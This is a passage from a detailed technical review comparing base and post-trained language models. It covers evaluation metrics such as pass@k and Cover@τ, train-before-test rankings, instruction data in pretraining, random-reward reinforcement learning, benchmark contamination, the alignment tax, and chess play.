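At very large k, pass@k stops distinguishing between models. For any p above zero, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ approaches 1 as k grows, and no language model gives any answer a probability of exactly zero. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its prompt and picks every token at random. Given enough tries, it would write a correct proof of any provable theorem, but hardly anyone would say it could do mathematics.

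Guessing becomes a practical problem when a test has few possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) used a set of probability problems whose answers took only about 30 different values. The starting model, an instruct model rather than a true base model, reached a pass@k of 100% at 8,192 tries. A program that picked one of 30 answers at random would have a pass@1 of 3% and a pass@256 above 99.9%. With 1,000 possible answers, its pass@256 would be about 23%, so a guesser's score depends on the number of possible answers as much as on k.

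One remedy is to keep k small. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32 for this reason. Dragoi and colleagues instead specify how reliably a model must solve a problem. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its tries. In the example with the crossing curves, the base model covers 80% of the problems at τ = 0.02, both models cover 60% at τ = 0.25, and at τ = 0.5 the tuned model still covers 60% while the base model covers none.

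The two measures are closely related:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ × Cover@τ dτ

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ. At k = 1 the weights are equal. At k = 256, more than 99% of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.02, so pass@256 barely measures whether a model solves a problem reliably.

On a harder version of the probability problems, Dragoi and colleagues' starting model beat its RLVR-trained versions at large k, but its coverage dropped sharply when they raised τ to just 0.025. Cover@τ isn't neutral either, because a high threshold favors consistency, which is one of the main things post-training teaches. Someone who values base models for their rare successes has no reason to accept a threshold of 0.5.

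### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples is correct, but a user also has to find the correct one. This is easy for a program with a good set of tests, because the user can run every attempt and keep one that passes. For a historical question or a philosophical argument, the user may have no way to recognize the correct answer without already knowing it.

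Users without a checker can turn to common substitutes such as majority voting, in which the software picks the most frequent answer, but these often miss rare successes. Voting usually works on the 60% of problems that the base model solves with a chance of 0.3, as long as no single wrong answer is more common than the correct one. On the harder 20%, 256 tries would yield about five correct answers and 251 wrong ones, and voting would almost certainly pick a wrong one. *AGPO* prefers pass@k to voting as a measure of a model's limits because voting can overlook correct answers that the model did produce.

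The person working in Loom is this kind of checker. An automatic checker that looks only at the final number will accept a lucky guess or the result of two errors that cancel out. Some researchers therefore also require the written reasoning to be correct, though checking this is much harder than comparing two numbers.

### The same training for every model

The idea of fine-tuning models equally before testing them came from a comparison of 56 base models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024). With the same amount of pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and by 19 points on GSM8K.

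Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 worked examples for mathematics. The remaining difference between newer and older models was small and no longer statistically significant. The newer models had probably scored higher before because they had seen more text resembling the tests during pretraining. To check this explanation, the researchers trained some copies of the older models on such text and left others unchanged, which produced a similar gap. After they fine-tuned both groups on the same data, the gap disappeared.

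*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied the method to 61 base and chat models on 24 tests. The paper uses "potential" for a model's score after equal fine-tuning, as opposed to its performance as released. On one question-answering test, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B ranked 2nd and its chat version 24th before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, they ranked 3rd and 4th. The base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B moved from 1st and 17th to 1st and 2nd.

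Rankings on different tests also became more alike after fine-tuning. Two tests put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and about 88% afterwards. These figures are converted from the paper's average correlations and ignore ties. A base model's skill at predicting new text was a good guide to its rank after fine-tuning. Both results fit the view that pretraining largely determines how capable a model can become, at least for models of up to 14 billion parameters on short tests.

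The choice of training data matters more for reasoning. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small base model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Fixing the amount of fine-tuning therefore doesn't define a single measure of capability.

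They replaced the training data with two short rounds of reinforcement learning. The first uses one problem with a known answer. The second uses the test problems without their answers and rewards the model for agreeing with the majority of its own samples. Before this training, reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than their base. After every model received the training, the gap nearly disappeared. On MATH-500, the gap between a small Llama base model and a version trained with reinforcement learning shrank from 49 points to about 6, mostly because the base model's score rose from 0.6% to 40.5%.

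Wang and Heckel trained on the test's own questions, but they got nearly the same scores on a half of MATH-500 that they kept out of training. The single known answer can matter a great deal. On a set of medical cases, one model trained without it learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because it was rewarded just for agreeing with itself.

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had been trained on R1's worked solutions, were an exception. They stayed consistently ahead of the base model after the extra training, which suggests that a model can learn something from a stronger model's solutions that it doesn't learn from practicing the task. Their true lead may be larger than measured, because Wang and Heckel limited every response to 3,072 tokens and such models often write much more.

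Someone who thinks tuning adds abilities can object that comparing models after equal fine-tuning is circular, because if reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities, applying it to the base model will close the gap too. The objection is fair when the extra training is heavy, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that comparing models on equal terms generally takes a lot of fine-tuning. It is weaker against Wang and Heckel, because one known answer and the model's own majority votes contain little outside information about mathematics. But voting is a poor reward for programming, where correct programs can differ in every line, and Wang and Heckel have not tried their method on agent tasks, where the case for new abilities is strongest.

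### Whether a base model's answer is an attempt

All four measures count a wrong answer as a failure. Chan and colleagues deny that this makes sense for a base model. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A test of a model's ability should measure what its training optimised it to do.
2. Pretraining optimises a base model to continue text plausibly, whether or not the continuation is true or logically valid.
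3. When a base model gives a correct answer, the correctness is therefore incidental, and when it gives a wrong one, the answer need not be a failed attempt at the right one.
4. Post-training does optimise a model to answer correctly, so a chat model's wrong answer is much better evidence of a real limitation.

They conclude that researchers can't infer a base model's reasoning limits or biases from its mistakes, or assume that a chat model built on it will have the same limits or biases.

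An analogy supports the first step. Suppose developers train image classifiers only to tell benign tumours from malignant ones, then test how well they predict patients' gender and find that they do worse on older patients. It would be wrong to conclude that classifiers of this type are biased at predicting gender, because nobody trained these ones to do it. Classifiers trained to predict gender might not show this pattern.

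Even if most answers in good pretraining data are correct, a plausible continuation can still give a wrong one. Chan and colleagues give the example of a textbook that prints "C" after a multiple-choice question and then explains why C is incorrect. A base model that continues a question in this way has produced good textbook prose, but the software that grades such tests often reads only the "C" and marks it wrong. The researchers found real passages of this kind in the pretraining data for OLMo 2, including one on a common mistake about supply and demand.

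### Ann's lunch and Sam's dinner

Chan and colleagues also ran an experiment to show how valid reasoning could appear by accident. They started from two mechanisms that earlier research had found in language models. One picks out the name that appears only once in the text. The other detects when a word has appeared before and copies whatever followed it.

Given the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,", the two mechanisms together produce "Sam made dinner", because Sam is the name that has appeared only once and "made dinner" followed it. This conclusion is valid. If we change the second sentence to "Sam made dinner.", the same mechanisms produce "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow, since Sam might have made dinner even if Ann hadn't had lunch. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent.

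The researchers combined 20 pairs of names with 380 pairs of actions to make 7,600 prompts of each kind, and gave them to 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds with the predicted sentence. A few, such as the smallest Gemma 3, did so less often on the invalid prompts, but they tended to commit the same fallacy in a garbled version of the sentence, with the wrong tense or the two actions mixed up.

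This is good evidence that a base model will complete a bad argument as readily as a good one, but weaker evidence about what base models can do. Someone who has written "Sam made dinner. Therefore," will almost certainly go on to commit the fallacy, so even a perfect logician asked to predict the next words might write "Ann had lunch." The experiment didn't include chat models, or prompts in which the author had already rejected some invalid arguments. The researchers also didn't look inside the 13 models to confirm that the two mechanisms produced the answers.

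### Failures and successes

A few-shot prompt can make the correct answer the plausible one. Suppose that one in 20 pages of questions and answers contains deliberate mistakes, and that half of the answers on those pages are right. After five correct answers in a row, the chance that the page is one of these falls from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 600. A base model that has learned such regularities should then assign a high probability to another correct answer. Similarly, Codex wrote better code after correct examples than after buggy ones.

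Chan and colleagues accept that worked examples could solve the problem in theory. In practice, they say, examples often create new problems, because the model may merely copy the format of the answers or the frequency of each label. They say other ways of steering a base model may well work too, but the researcher has to show that they did.

The reply is persuasive for tests with a few fixed labels, where copying the pattern can raise a score by itself, but much less so for problems with open answers. DeepSeek's base model solved 80.7% of MATH-500 with five examples in its prompt, and copying their format would not produce the right answers to hundreds of different problems.

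Success is therefore better evidence about a base model's ability than failure is. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the prompt made some other text more likely, but reliable success on varied problems is hard to explain unless the model has the ability. This is true even if the ability is incidental to the training objective. If the tumour classifiers predicted gender correctly for 95% of patients, it would be odd to deny that they could do it just because they weren't trained to.

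The logic experiment adds the condition that the test must rule out shortcuts. A researcher who had used only the valid prompts would have seen what looked like near-perfect logic. Harding and Sharadin make the same point with the vase expert, who might be sorting the vases by their condition. If all the forgeries are damaged and all the Mings are well kept, he will get every vase right. Only a damaged Ming or a well-kept forgery would reveal the shortcut.

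With that condition, the argument mostly limits what researchers can conclude from a base model's low score. This weakens the case that tuning adds abilities, because a chat model may do better on a plain request by reasoning better, by being more likely to answer the question, or both. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate. They don't object to developers tracking progress with base models' test scores, since these often predict the scores after post-training.

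The argument also depends on the pretraining data. Many developers now include large numbers of questions with correct answers, which weakens the distinction between plausible and correct answers. Chan and colleagues reply that pretraining data still contains faulty reasoning that nobody has deliberately removed, whereas developers select post-training data for correctness. This difference is one of degree, and it shrinks as developers filter their pretraining data more carefully.

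## Whether today's base models are free of chat training

Comparisons of base and chat models assume that the base model is untuned. That was true of GPT-3. Today's base models still learn by predicting the next token, but developers now train them on text that they used to save for post-training. Arcee AI writes in *Trinity Large*, a post announcing its latest open model, that most "base" releases have some instruction data "baked in".

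### What developers now mix into pretraining

Some of the added text consists of questions and answers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes how Yandex had language models rewrite web pages in several forms to teach facts. One form turned a passage about the founding of Saint Petersburg into a question about the century in which the city was founded, followed by the answer. In a short trial, a model trained on repeated copies of encyclopedia pages scored 59.5% on a quiz about them, and adding rewrites and questions raised the score by 6.9 points.

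Yandex rewrote mathematics pages in 19 such forms, including school problems with worked solutions and dialogues between a teacher and a student. Rewriting only about a tenth of its mathematical web pages produced 115 billion tokens. Machine-written text makes up about 13% of the training mix for Poolside's model Laguna XS.2, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). Arcee's supplier generated more than 8 trillion tokens of such text for a 17-trillion-token dataset. Much of this machine-written text is rephrased web text, which few people would call chat training.

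Other additions are much closer to post-training data. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) notes that Olmo 3's mid-training includes instruction data and "thinking traces", the long working that reasoning models write. The pretraining of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano includes SFT-style examples. The agent transcripts that Singhal and colleagues added to another Nemotron model even had a chat template. One motive is to prepare the model for later training. *PRISM* (2026), a study of mid-training, includes some instruction data because earlier work found that it makes reinforcement learning more stable.

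This works much like SFT, and even a small share of such data can matter. If 1% of a 100-billion-token mid-training mix consisted of instructions with responses, at 500 tokens each, the model would see two million examples, 2,000 times as many as were used to fine-tune LIMA. The surrounding text would dilute their effect, but the model would still get a lot of practice at answering.

### A reasoning stage before the release

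Yandex ended the pretraining of its model with 280 billion tokens of reasoning and agent data, about 1.5% of the total. Some of the mathematics came from public post-training datasets. The team's rationale was that reinforcement learning may mostly make more likely the solutions that a base model can already produce, so the model should learn to produce them before post-training starts. Yandex released only the checkpoint from after this stage, but *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* gives scores for both:

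| Test | Before the reasoning stage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, solved within 32 tries | 33.3% | 96.7% |
| Codeforces in C++, solved within 8 tries | 23.3% | 68.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, solved within 5 tries, no worked example | 37.1% | 80.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, solved within 5 tries, one worked example | 63.1% | 69.0% |
| MATH-500, with worked examples | 86.6% | 91.1% |

AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, so the model went from solving 10 of them to solving 29. Someone who tested only the released "base model" would find that it can solve nearly all of AIME within 32 tries. They could correctly conclude that reinforcement learning has almost nothing left to add to this checkpoint, but they would find out little about what a model learns from ordinary text.

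The two LiveCodeBench rows suggest that the stage partly made existing ability easier to reach. The model did much better with a worked example before the stage, but better without one afterwards. The gain is 44 points when neither checkpoint gets an example, but only about 18 when each gets the prompt that suits it better. Yandex also gave both checkpoints the same SFT, after which the later one led by just 3.8 points on a mathematics competition and 6.6 on Codeforces, in single tries. But it led by 54.2% to 31.0% on the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, so the stage had taught it something that the SFT alone did not.

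### Base models from before such data

A few developers have released base models trained with less chat-style data. ByteDance's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* (2025) announced two base models with 36 billion parameters, one trained with synthetic instruction data and one without. ByteDance released the second because instruction data might interfere with research on post-training. Including the data raised most benchmark scores, and ByteDance made the model trained with it the standard base model.

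Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, measured how well the Seed-OSS models predict ordinary text. Their results convert to an average loss of about 2.61 bits per token for both base versions, with and without instruction data, and 3.20 for the chat version. By this measure, the instruction data changed the base model far less than post-training did. A recent base model can therefore have seen many instructions and still be far from a chat model.

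Arcee's cleaner version, TrueBase, is a checkpoint of the 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large taken after 10 trillion tokens, before the run included any instruction data. Arcee recommends it to researchers who want to see what pretraining alone produces. It is less useful for isolating the effect of instruction data, because the finished base model also trained on 7 trillion more tokens. TrueBase also contains machine-written text. If Arcee used all of the 8 trillion synthetic tokens, at least a trillion of them went into TrueBase, because only 7 trillion tokens of training remained after it.

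The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and many intermediate checkpoints of its Olmo models. Researchers can therefore test the same model just before and just after mid-training begins, or repeat the mid-training with altered data.

### Chatbot text on the web

Leaving out instruction data doesn't keep out chatbot text, because people have been posting ChatGPT's responses online since late 2022. Lin, one of the researchers behind the URIAL prompt, reported that the base version of Llama 3 8B often names OpenAI as its maker. This evidence is anecdotal, and Lin gave no rate. The prompt may also explain the behavior, since it describes an AI assistant and the model could have learned to connect AI assistants with OpenAI from ordinary news articles.

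In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three small base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests.

Two of the base models were newer than ChatGPT, and many of their refusals read like a chat model's. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web pages collected before ChatGPT came out. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, but often in short, blunt statements, unlike the long explanations of its chat version. Chatbot text therefore seems to explain the style of the newer refusals better than it explains why base models refuse at all. The exact refusal rates are less informative because they depend on the prompt, and a comment on the post gives a rate of only 13% for Pythia 12B, another older base model.

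### Okay and chicken

The word "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3 7B's mid-training data. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made the base model start its responses with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

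To test whether training data could create such a cue, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token mid-training mix. They then trained one copy of a checkpoint on the original mix and another on the edited mix, and made both start their responses with "Chicken". The first copy solved 2.4% of the MATH-500 problems. Given a factorisation problem, for example, it made up a different one about chicken nuggets. The second copy solved 37.2%.

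A similar edit replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose". After training on the edited text, the model scored 17% when the prompt included "Think duck duck goose", up from 6%, and 15% when the prompt included "Think step by step".

So a base model's habit of careful reasoning can depend on text from the end of pretraining. But Olmo 3 didn't learn all of it then. "Okay" still worked in the copy trained on the edited mix, at 38.3%, and Wang and colleagues found that it improved accuracy even before mid-training. When a short cue brings a recent base model up to the level of a reasoning model, the result shows that the ability was there before reinforcement learning, but a model trained only on human text might not have it.

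### Random rewards

The best-known example of how much a result can depend on the choice of base model comes from RLVR. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss instead of checking its answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, still improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Even rewarding wrong answers raised its score by 24.1 points.

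A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the model must have had the ability already. To explain why random rewards would favour good responses over bad ones, Shao and colleagues point to a rule in GRPO, their training algorithm, that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. As a side effect, the rule strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to write its working as Python code, which it couldn't run. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of such solutions from 65% to over 90%.

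Shao and colleagues report that, before training, solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without code 28.0%. If those accuracies had stayed the same, a rise in the share of solutions with code from 65% to 90% would have added only about 8 points to overall accuracy. The training must therefore have improved something else as well.

Random rewards usually failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and sometimes made them worse. Many RLVR studies at the time had used only Qwen models, and Shao and colleagues advised researchers to test their methods on other model families too.

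Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that Qwen had been trained on the MATH-500 test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%. Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems. It completed none of the problems on a test from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release.

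Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic problems. It improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones. They also found that Qwen's chat template sharply lowered the base model's starting score on MATH-500, so much of the apparent gain from training only restored the performance it had without the template.

But memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran random-reward training on successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, using newly generated arithmetic problems. At the end of the main pretraining, random rewards raised accuracy by 4.3 points on average. After only 5 billion tokens of mid-training, about 0.1% more text, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs produced most of this gain.

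Mao and colleagues tested whether the later checkpoint gained more only because it wrote better responses, so that more good ones earned a reward by chance. They trained both checkpoints on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint still gained more on average, whichever of the two had written the responses, so the model itself had changed in a way that made it gain more from the same training.

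With correct rewards, the earlier checkpoint gained an average of 79.5 points from a starting score of 2.5%. The main pretraining had therefore already given it most of what it needed to learn these problems quickly, and mid-training made that ability much easier to bring out. The effect of random rewards was also erratic. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three of them. That may be why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit in OLMo 2.

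*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, calls the cause of the gains an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and settings. Whatever the cause, an improvement in Qwen after light training is weak evidence about Llama or about base models in general. Some of the evidence that tuning only exposes existing ability has this limitation. For example, Wang and Heckel's finding that brief training nearly closes the gap between base and reasoning models came largely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although a small Llama model showed a similar pattern.

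### Which base models researchers can study

As of late 2026, researchers can download base models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, NVIDIA, ByteDance, Yandex, Arcee, the Allen Institute and several others. Some developers publish only tuned weights, so Yuan and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's gpt-oss and Microsoft's Phi-4. The strongest commercial models, including the current versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, have no public base version, so outsiders can't directly test what tuning did to the models most people use.

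The older claims about base models are also hard to test on today's base models. Janus's impressions were of code-davinci-002 and GPT-4 base, which both predate the routine use of thinking traces in pretraining. A 2026 base model that writes like a dull assistant is therefore little evidence against what janus saw in 2023. TrueBase or the cleaner Seed-OSS model would be a fairer substitute for the older models, though both still include text from the chatbot era in their training data.

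The base version of Qwen3.5 solved a far larger share of Qin and colleagues' software problems than GPT-4 base did of METR's agent tasks. The tasks and the amount of help differed, but some of the improvement may come from practice at agent tasks that developers have moved from post-training into pretraining. If so, a newer base model's success partly reflects the kind of training that base models are supposed to lack.

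## Results on knowledge, exam and skill tests

If tuning damages a model's overall capability, its scores on exams and skill tests should fall. Some studies report large falls, while others report gains or almost no change. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the researchers worded the prompts, sampled the answers and marked them.

### The alignment tax

OpenAI itself published the first evidence of damage. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's, but InstructGPT did worse on several public tests. Researchers call this an alignment tax, which *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) defines as a loss of performance on other language tasks that accompanies an improvement in people's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues give these scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with no worked examples in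 the prompt:

| Model | HellaSwag | DROP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 78.1% | 27.5 |
| After SFT | 75.3% | 15.8 |
| After RLHF | 74.3% | 13.1 |
| After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in | 80.7% | 15.2 |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible ending to a short description. DROP consists of questions about a passage, many of which need counting or arithmetic. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning more than made up the loss on HellaSwag, but it recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP. Reinforcement learning wasn't the main cause of the DROP loss, since four-fifths of it had already appeared after SFT.

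Some of that loss may be due to style. DROP's score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. If the reference is a single word and the model puts it in a five-word sentence, the answer scores 0.33 instead of 1, although it is correct.

The tax also depends on how the model is trained. When Ouyang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT for twice as long as usual, its scores on DROP and another reading test fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards* replaced the learned reward model with simple rules and found that performance on other tasks dropped more sharply when the rules ignored whether a response was relevant to the question. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) still found a severe tax from ordinary SFT on tests that included GSM8K, MMLU and the science exam GPQA. The tax was smaller with a version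 of SFT that limits how much each update can change the model.

### GPT-4's exams

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 base, which janus praised, with the version after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of OpenAI's exam collection. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%.

Scores on individual exams changed much more. After RLHF, they rose by 12 points on a chemistry olympiad paper, by 10 on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) and by 5 on the law school admission test. They fell by 7 points on the writing part of the SAT, a college entrance exam, by 6 on art history and by 9 on AP Calculus BC, an advanced school exam. Some readers took the calculus result as a sign that RLHF had masked the model's mathematical ability, which an unusual prompt might bring back.

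That is possible, but the exam has only 45 multiple-choice questions, so 9 points is about four questions. If a model had a 62% chance of getting each question right, its score on an exam of that length would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. The mathematics results are also mixed, with the GRE up by 10 points and SAT mathematics down by 5. Chance affects the average over all the exams much less.

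RLHF harmed GPT-4's calibration but seems to have barely changed the knowledge that these exams test. GPT-4 base could still have been better at open-ended writing. OpenAI didn't compare the two models on free-response questions because its sampling method for those answers probably favoured the model that follows instructions. Still, a model that was much smarter in general should have shown some advantage on several hundred exam questions.

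### Large leads for base models

The most striking recent results in favour of base models come from Munjal and colleagues. They compared eight base models with their chat versions, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. They gave each model 20 tries at every problem and reported pass@20. These are some of the results on GSM8K:

| Model | Base, no examples | Chat, no examples | Base, eight examples | Chat, eight examples |
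|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

Without worked examples, the base model led in seven of the eight pairs, by as much as 32.7 points for Llama 3 70B. With eight examples in the prompt, base and chat models each led in four pairs, mostly by small margins. Munjal and colleagues conclude that chat models depend on examples to reason well, while base models already reason without them.

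The chat models' scores make this hard to believe. Without examples, the chat version of Kimi-K2 scored 17 points lower than the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters. Something other than weaker knowledge of school mathematics must have lowered Kimi-K2's score.

The most likely cause is that the researchers sampled the two kinds of model differently. For a base model, the software took the 20 most likely first tokens and wrote one answer from each, always choosing the most likely next token after that, so all 20 answers began differently. A small language model then extracted the answer from each output. The chat models had to put their working and their answer into JSON, and the software sampled their 20 responses at a temperature of 0.05.

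At that temperature, the 20 responses are nearly identical. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the software picks the second only about once in 3,300 draws. The chat models therefore had close to one real attempt, while the base models had 20. A model that solves a problem in 30% of varied attempts will solve it within 20 tries 99.9% of the time, but if it repeats one attempt, its chance stays near 30%.

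The near-tie with examples also involved unequal sampling. The chat version of Kimi-K2 reached 95.8% in what was almost a single try, while its base model needed 20 varied tries to reach 97.9%. Munjal and colleagues left testing chat models with the same sampling to future work.

On MedCalc, a set of about a thousand medical calculations, Kimi-K2's base model scored 76.2% without an example, and its chat model scored 70.1%. With an example, the base model's lead grew, at 89.4% to 74.8%. That lead was 28 to 35 points on diagnoses, severity scores and risk scores, but at most 10 points in the other four categories. Many medical risk scores are small whole numbers, so some of the base model's correct answers may have been lucky guesses among its 20 varied tries.

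Some of the MedCalc figures also look like copying errors. The base Qwen3-8B model with no example has exactly the same scores in all seven categories as the base Qwen3-0.6B model with one example.

The choice of grader also affected the scores. On MATH-500, the base version of Qwen3-14B led its chat version by 10.8 points under one automatic grader and by 0.8 under another. For Kimi-K2, which version scored higher depended on the grader. One grader marked a correct fraction wrong because the model had used a different typesetting command for it, and both marked the answer "C" wrong where the key had the letter in brackets.

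Munjal and colleagues also used Math-Perturb, which alters competition problems so that a memorised method no longer works. Kimi-K2's chat version scored 94.2% on MATH-500 and 76.3% on the altered problems. They report these scores only for chat models, so the results can't show whether base models' scores would have dropped less.

The small models may be the most informative part of the study. On MATH-500, the chat version of Llama 3 3B scored 67.2% and its base version 29.0%, while SmolLM3 scored 86.2% as a chat model and 72.0% as a base model. Both chat versions also led clearly under the other grader. Since the sampling favoured the base models, tuning must have helped these two a good deal. The largest models don't support the same conclusion, because their base and chat versions scored within a few points of each other.

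### Chess

Chess was for a time the best-known example of a skill that tuning seemed to destroy. In November 2024, Dynomight had 13 language models play Stockfish at its weakest setting and published the results as *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, far outplayed all the others. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) called this the one surprise in the experiment. People who had tested the model a year earlier rated it at about 1800, the level of a good club player.

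A user can play against such a model by giving it the record of a game to continue. In an example by Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher, the record lists the players as Garry Kasparov, rated 2900, and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2800, and ends with White's first move, e4. The model continues with e5, a standard reply. The user adds White's next move to the record and runs the model again.

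This is the kind of text that pretraining teaches a network to predict. Dynomight proposed four possible explanations: large base models can play chess but instruction tuning ruins that ability, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct had seen more chess games, some network designs suit chess better, or different kinds of training data compete with one another.

The trouble with the first explanation is that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct isn't a base model. OpenAI had tuned it to follow instructions, but it continues plain text, with no chat template. Dynomight also found no comparable gap between base and chat models from other developers. (This second point is weaker than it looks. A reader objected that the base models had received a prompt written as an instruction, which would have handicapped them.)

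Karvonen found that GPT-4 lost many of its games to GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct by proposing illegal moves, so part of the difference was not due to strategy. A chat model receives the game inside a conversation, so it has to connect a request for a move with the game records it saw in pretraining.

A week later, Dynomight had a better explanation, which was that the chat format itself makes the play much worse. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) summarised it in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*. GPT-4o came close to GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct when the prompt included three worked examples and an instruction to repeat all the moves so far before giving the next one. Repeating the moves presumably helps because the model can then continue directly from the game record.

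GPT-4o could already play chess, but the format hid most of its ability. This fits better with tuning suppressing skills than with tuning erasing them. Training data probably explains why other companies' base models also played badly, since OpenAI had reportedly included many chess games, filtered for strong players, in its pretraining data. Outsiders can't test GPT-4o's own base model, so it may play better than GPT-4o does with any prompt.

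### The same conditions for both models

Some studies read the model's probabilities for the possible answers instead of sampling text. A base model therefore loses no points for rambling, and no grader has to interpret its output.

In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) used this method to test what models know about the population of the United States. For example, they asked how likely people of a certain age and income are to have diabetes, and compared the model's probabilities with national survey data. A score of 100 meant the two were statistically indistinguishable, and 0 meant the model did no better than an uninformed guess.

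On 94 tasks of this kind, the tuned version equalled or beat its base in all five model families, even though pretraining rewards a base model for matching frequencies, which might be expected to help it here. Tuning often raised a score from zero and less often lowered one.

Both kinds of model scored low. On a subset of the tasks, even the best models scored lower than someone would by giving each condition's overall rate for every group. The test therefore compares models that know little. People also don't write about illnesses in proportion to how common they are in the population.

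In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) took more care to suit the prompt to base models. They asked seven base models and their tuned versions whether texts met various criteria, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Every model got the same plain-text prompt, which began with six worked examples of unrelated, mechanical rules. The score measured agreement with the consensus of other models, where 1 meant roughly perfect agreement.

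The tuned models were ahead by about 0.035 on most criteria. On the criteria that were hardest for all models, their lead was only 0.008, which could be due to chance. Results varied a lot between pairs. Llama 3.1 8B gained more than 0.1 from tuning on most criteria, but the base version of Qwen2.5-32B beat its tuned version by 0.01 to 0.04. The Qwen pair was the only one to pass all three of the researchers' checks that the models were working properly with this prompt.

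The consensus came from tuned models, so it may have favoured them. Spangher and colleagues also used some simple rules for which a program could determine the true answers, such as whether a text is shorter than average. The base models did no better than their tuned versions on nearly all of these rules.

Whether a base model or its tuned version does better can depend on small details of the task. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested Qwen3 models of several sizes on sentences where the right next word depends on a later one. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Most of the base models were slightly better at this than their tuned versions.

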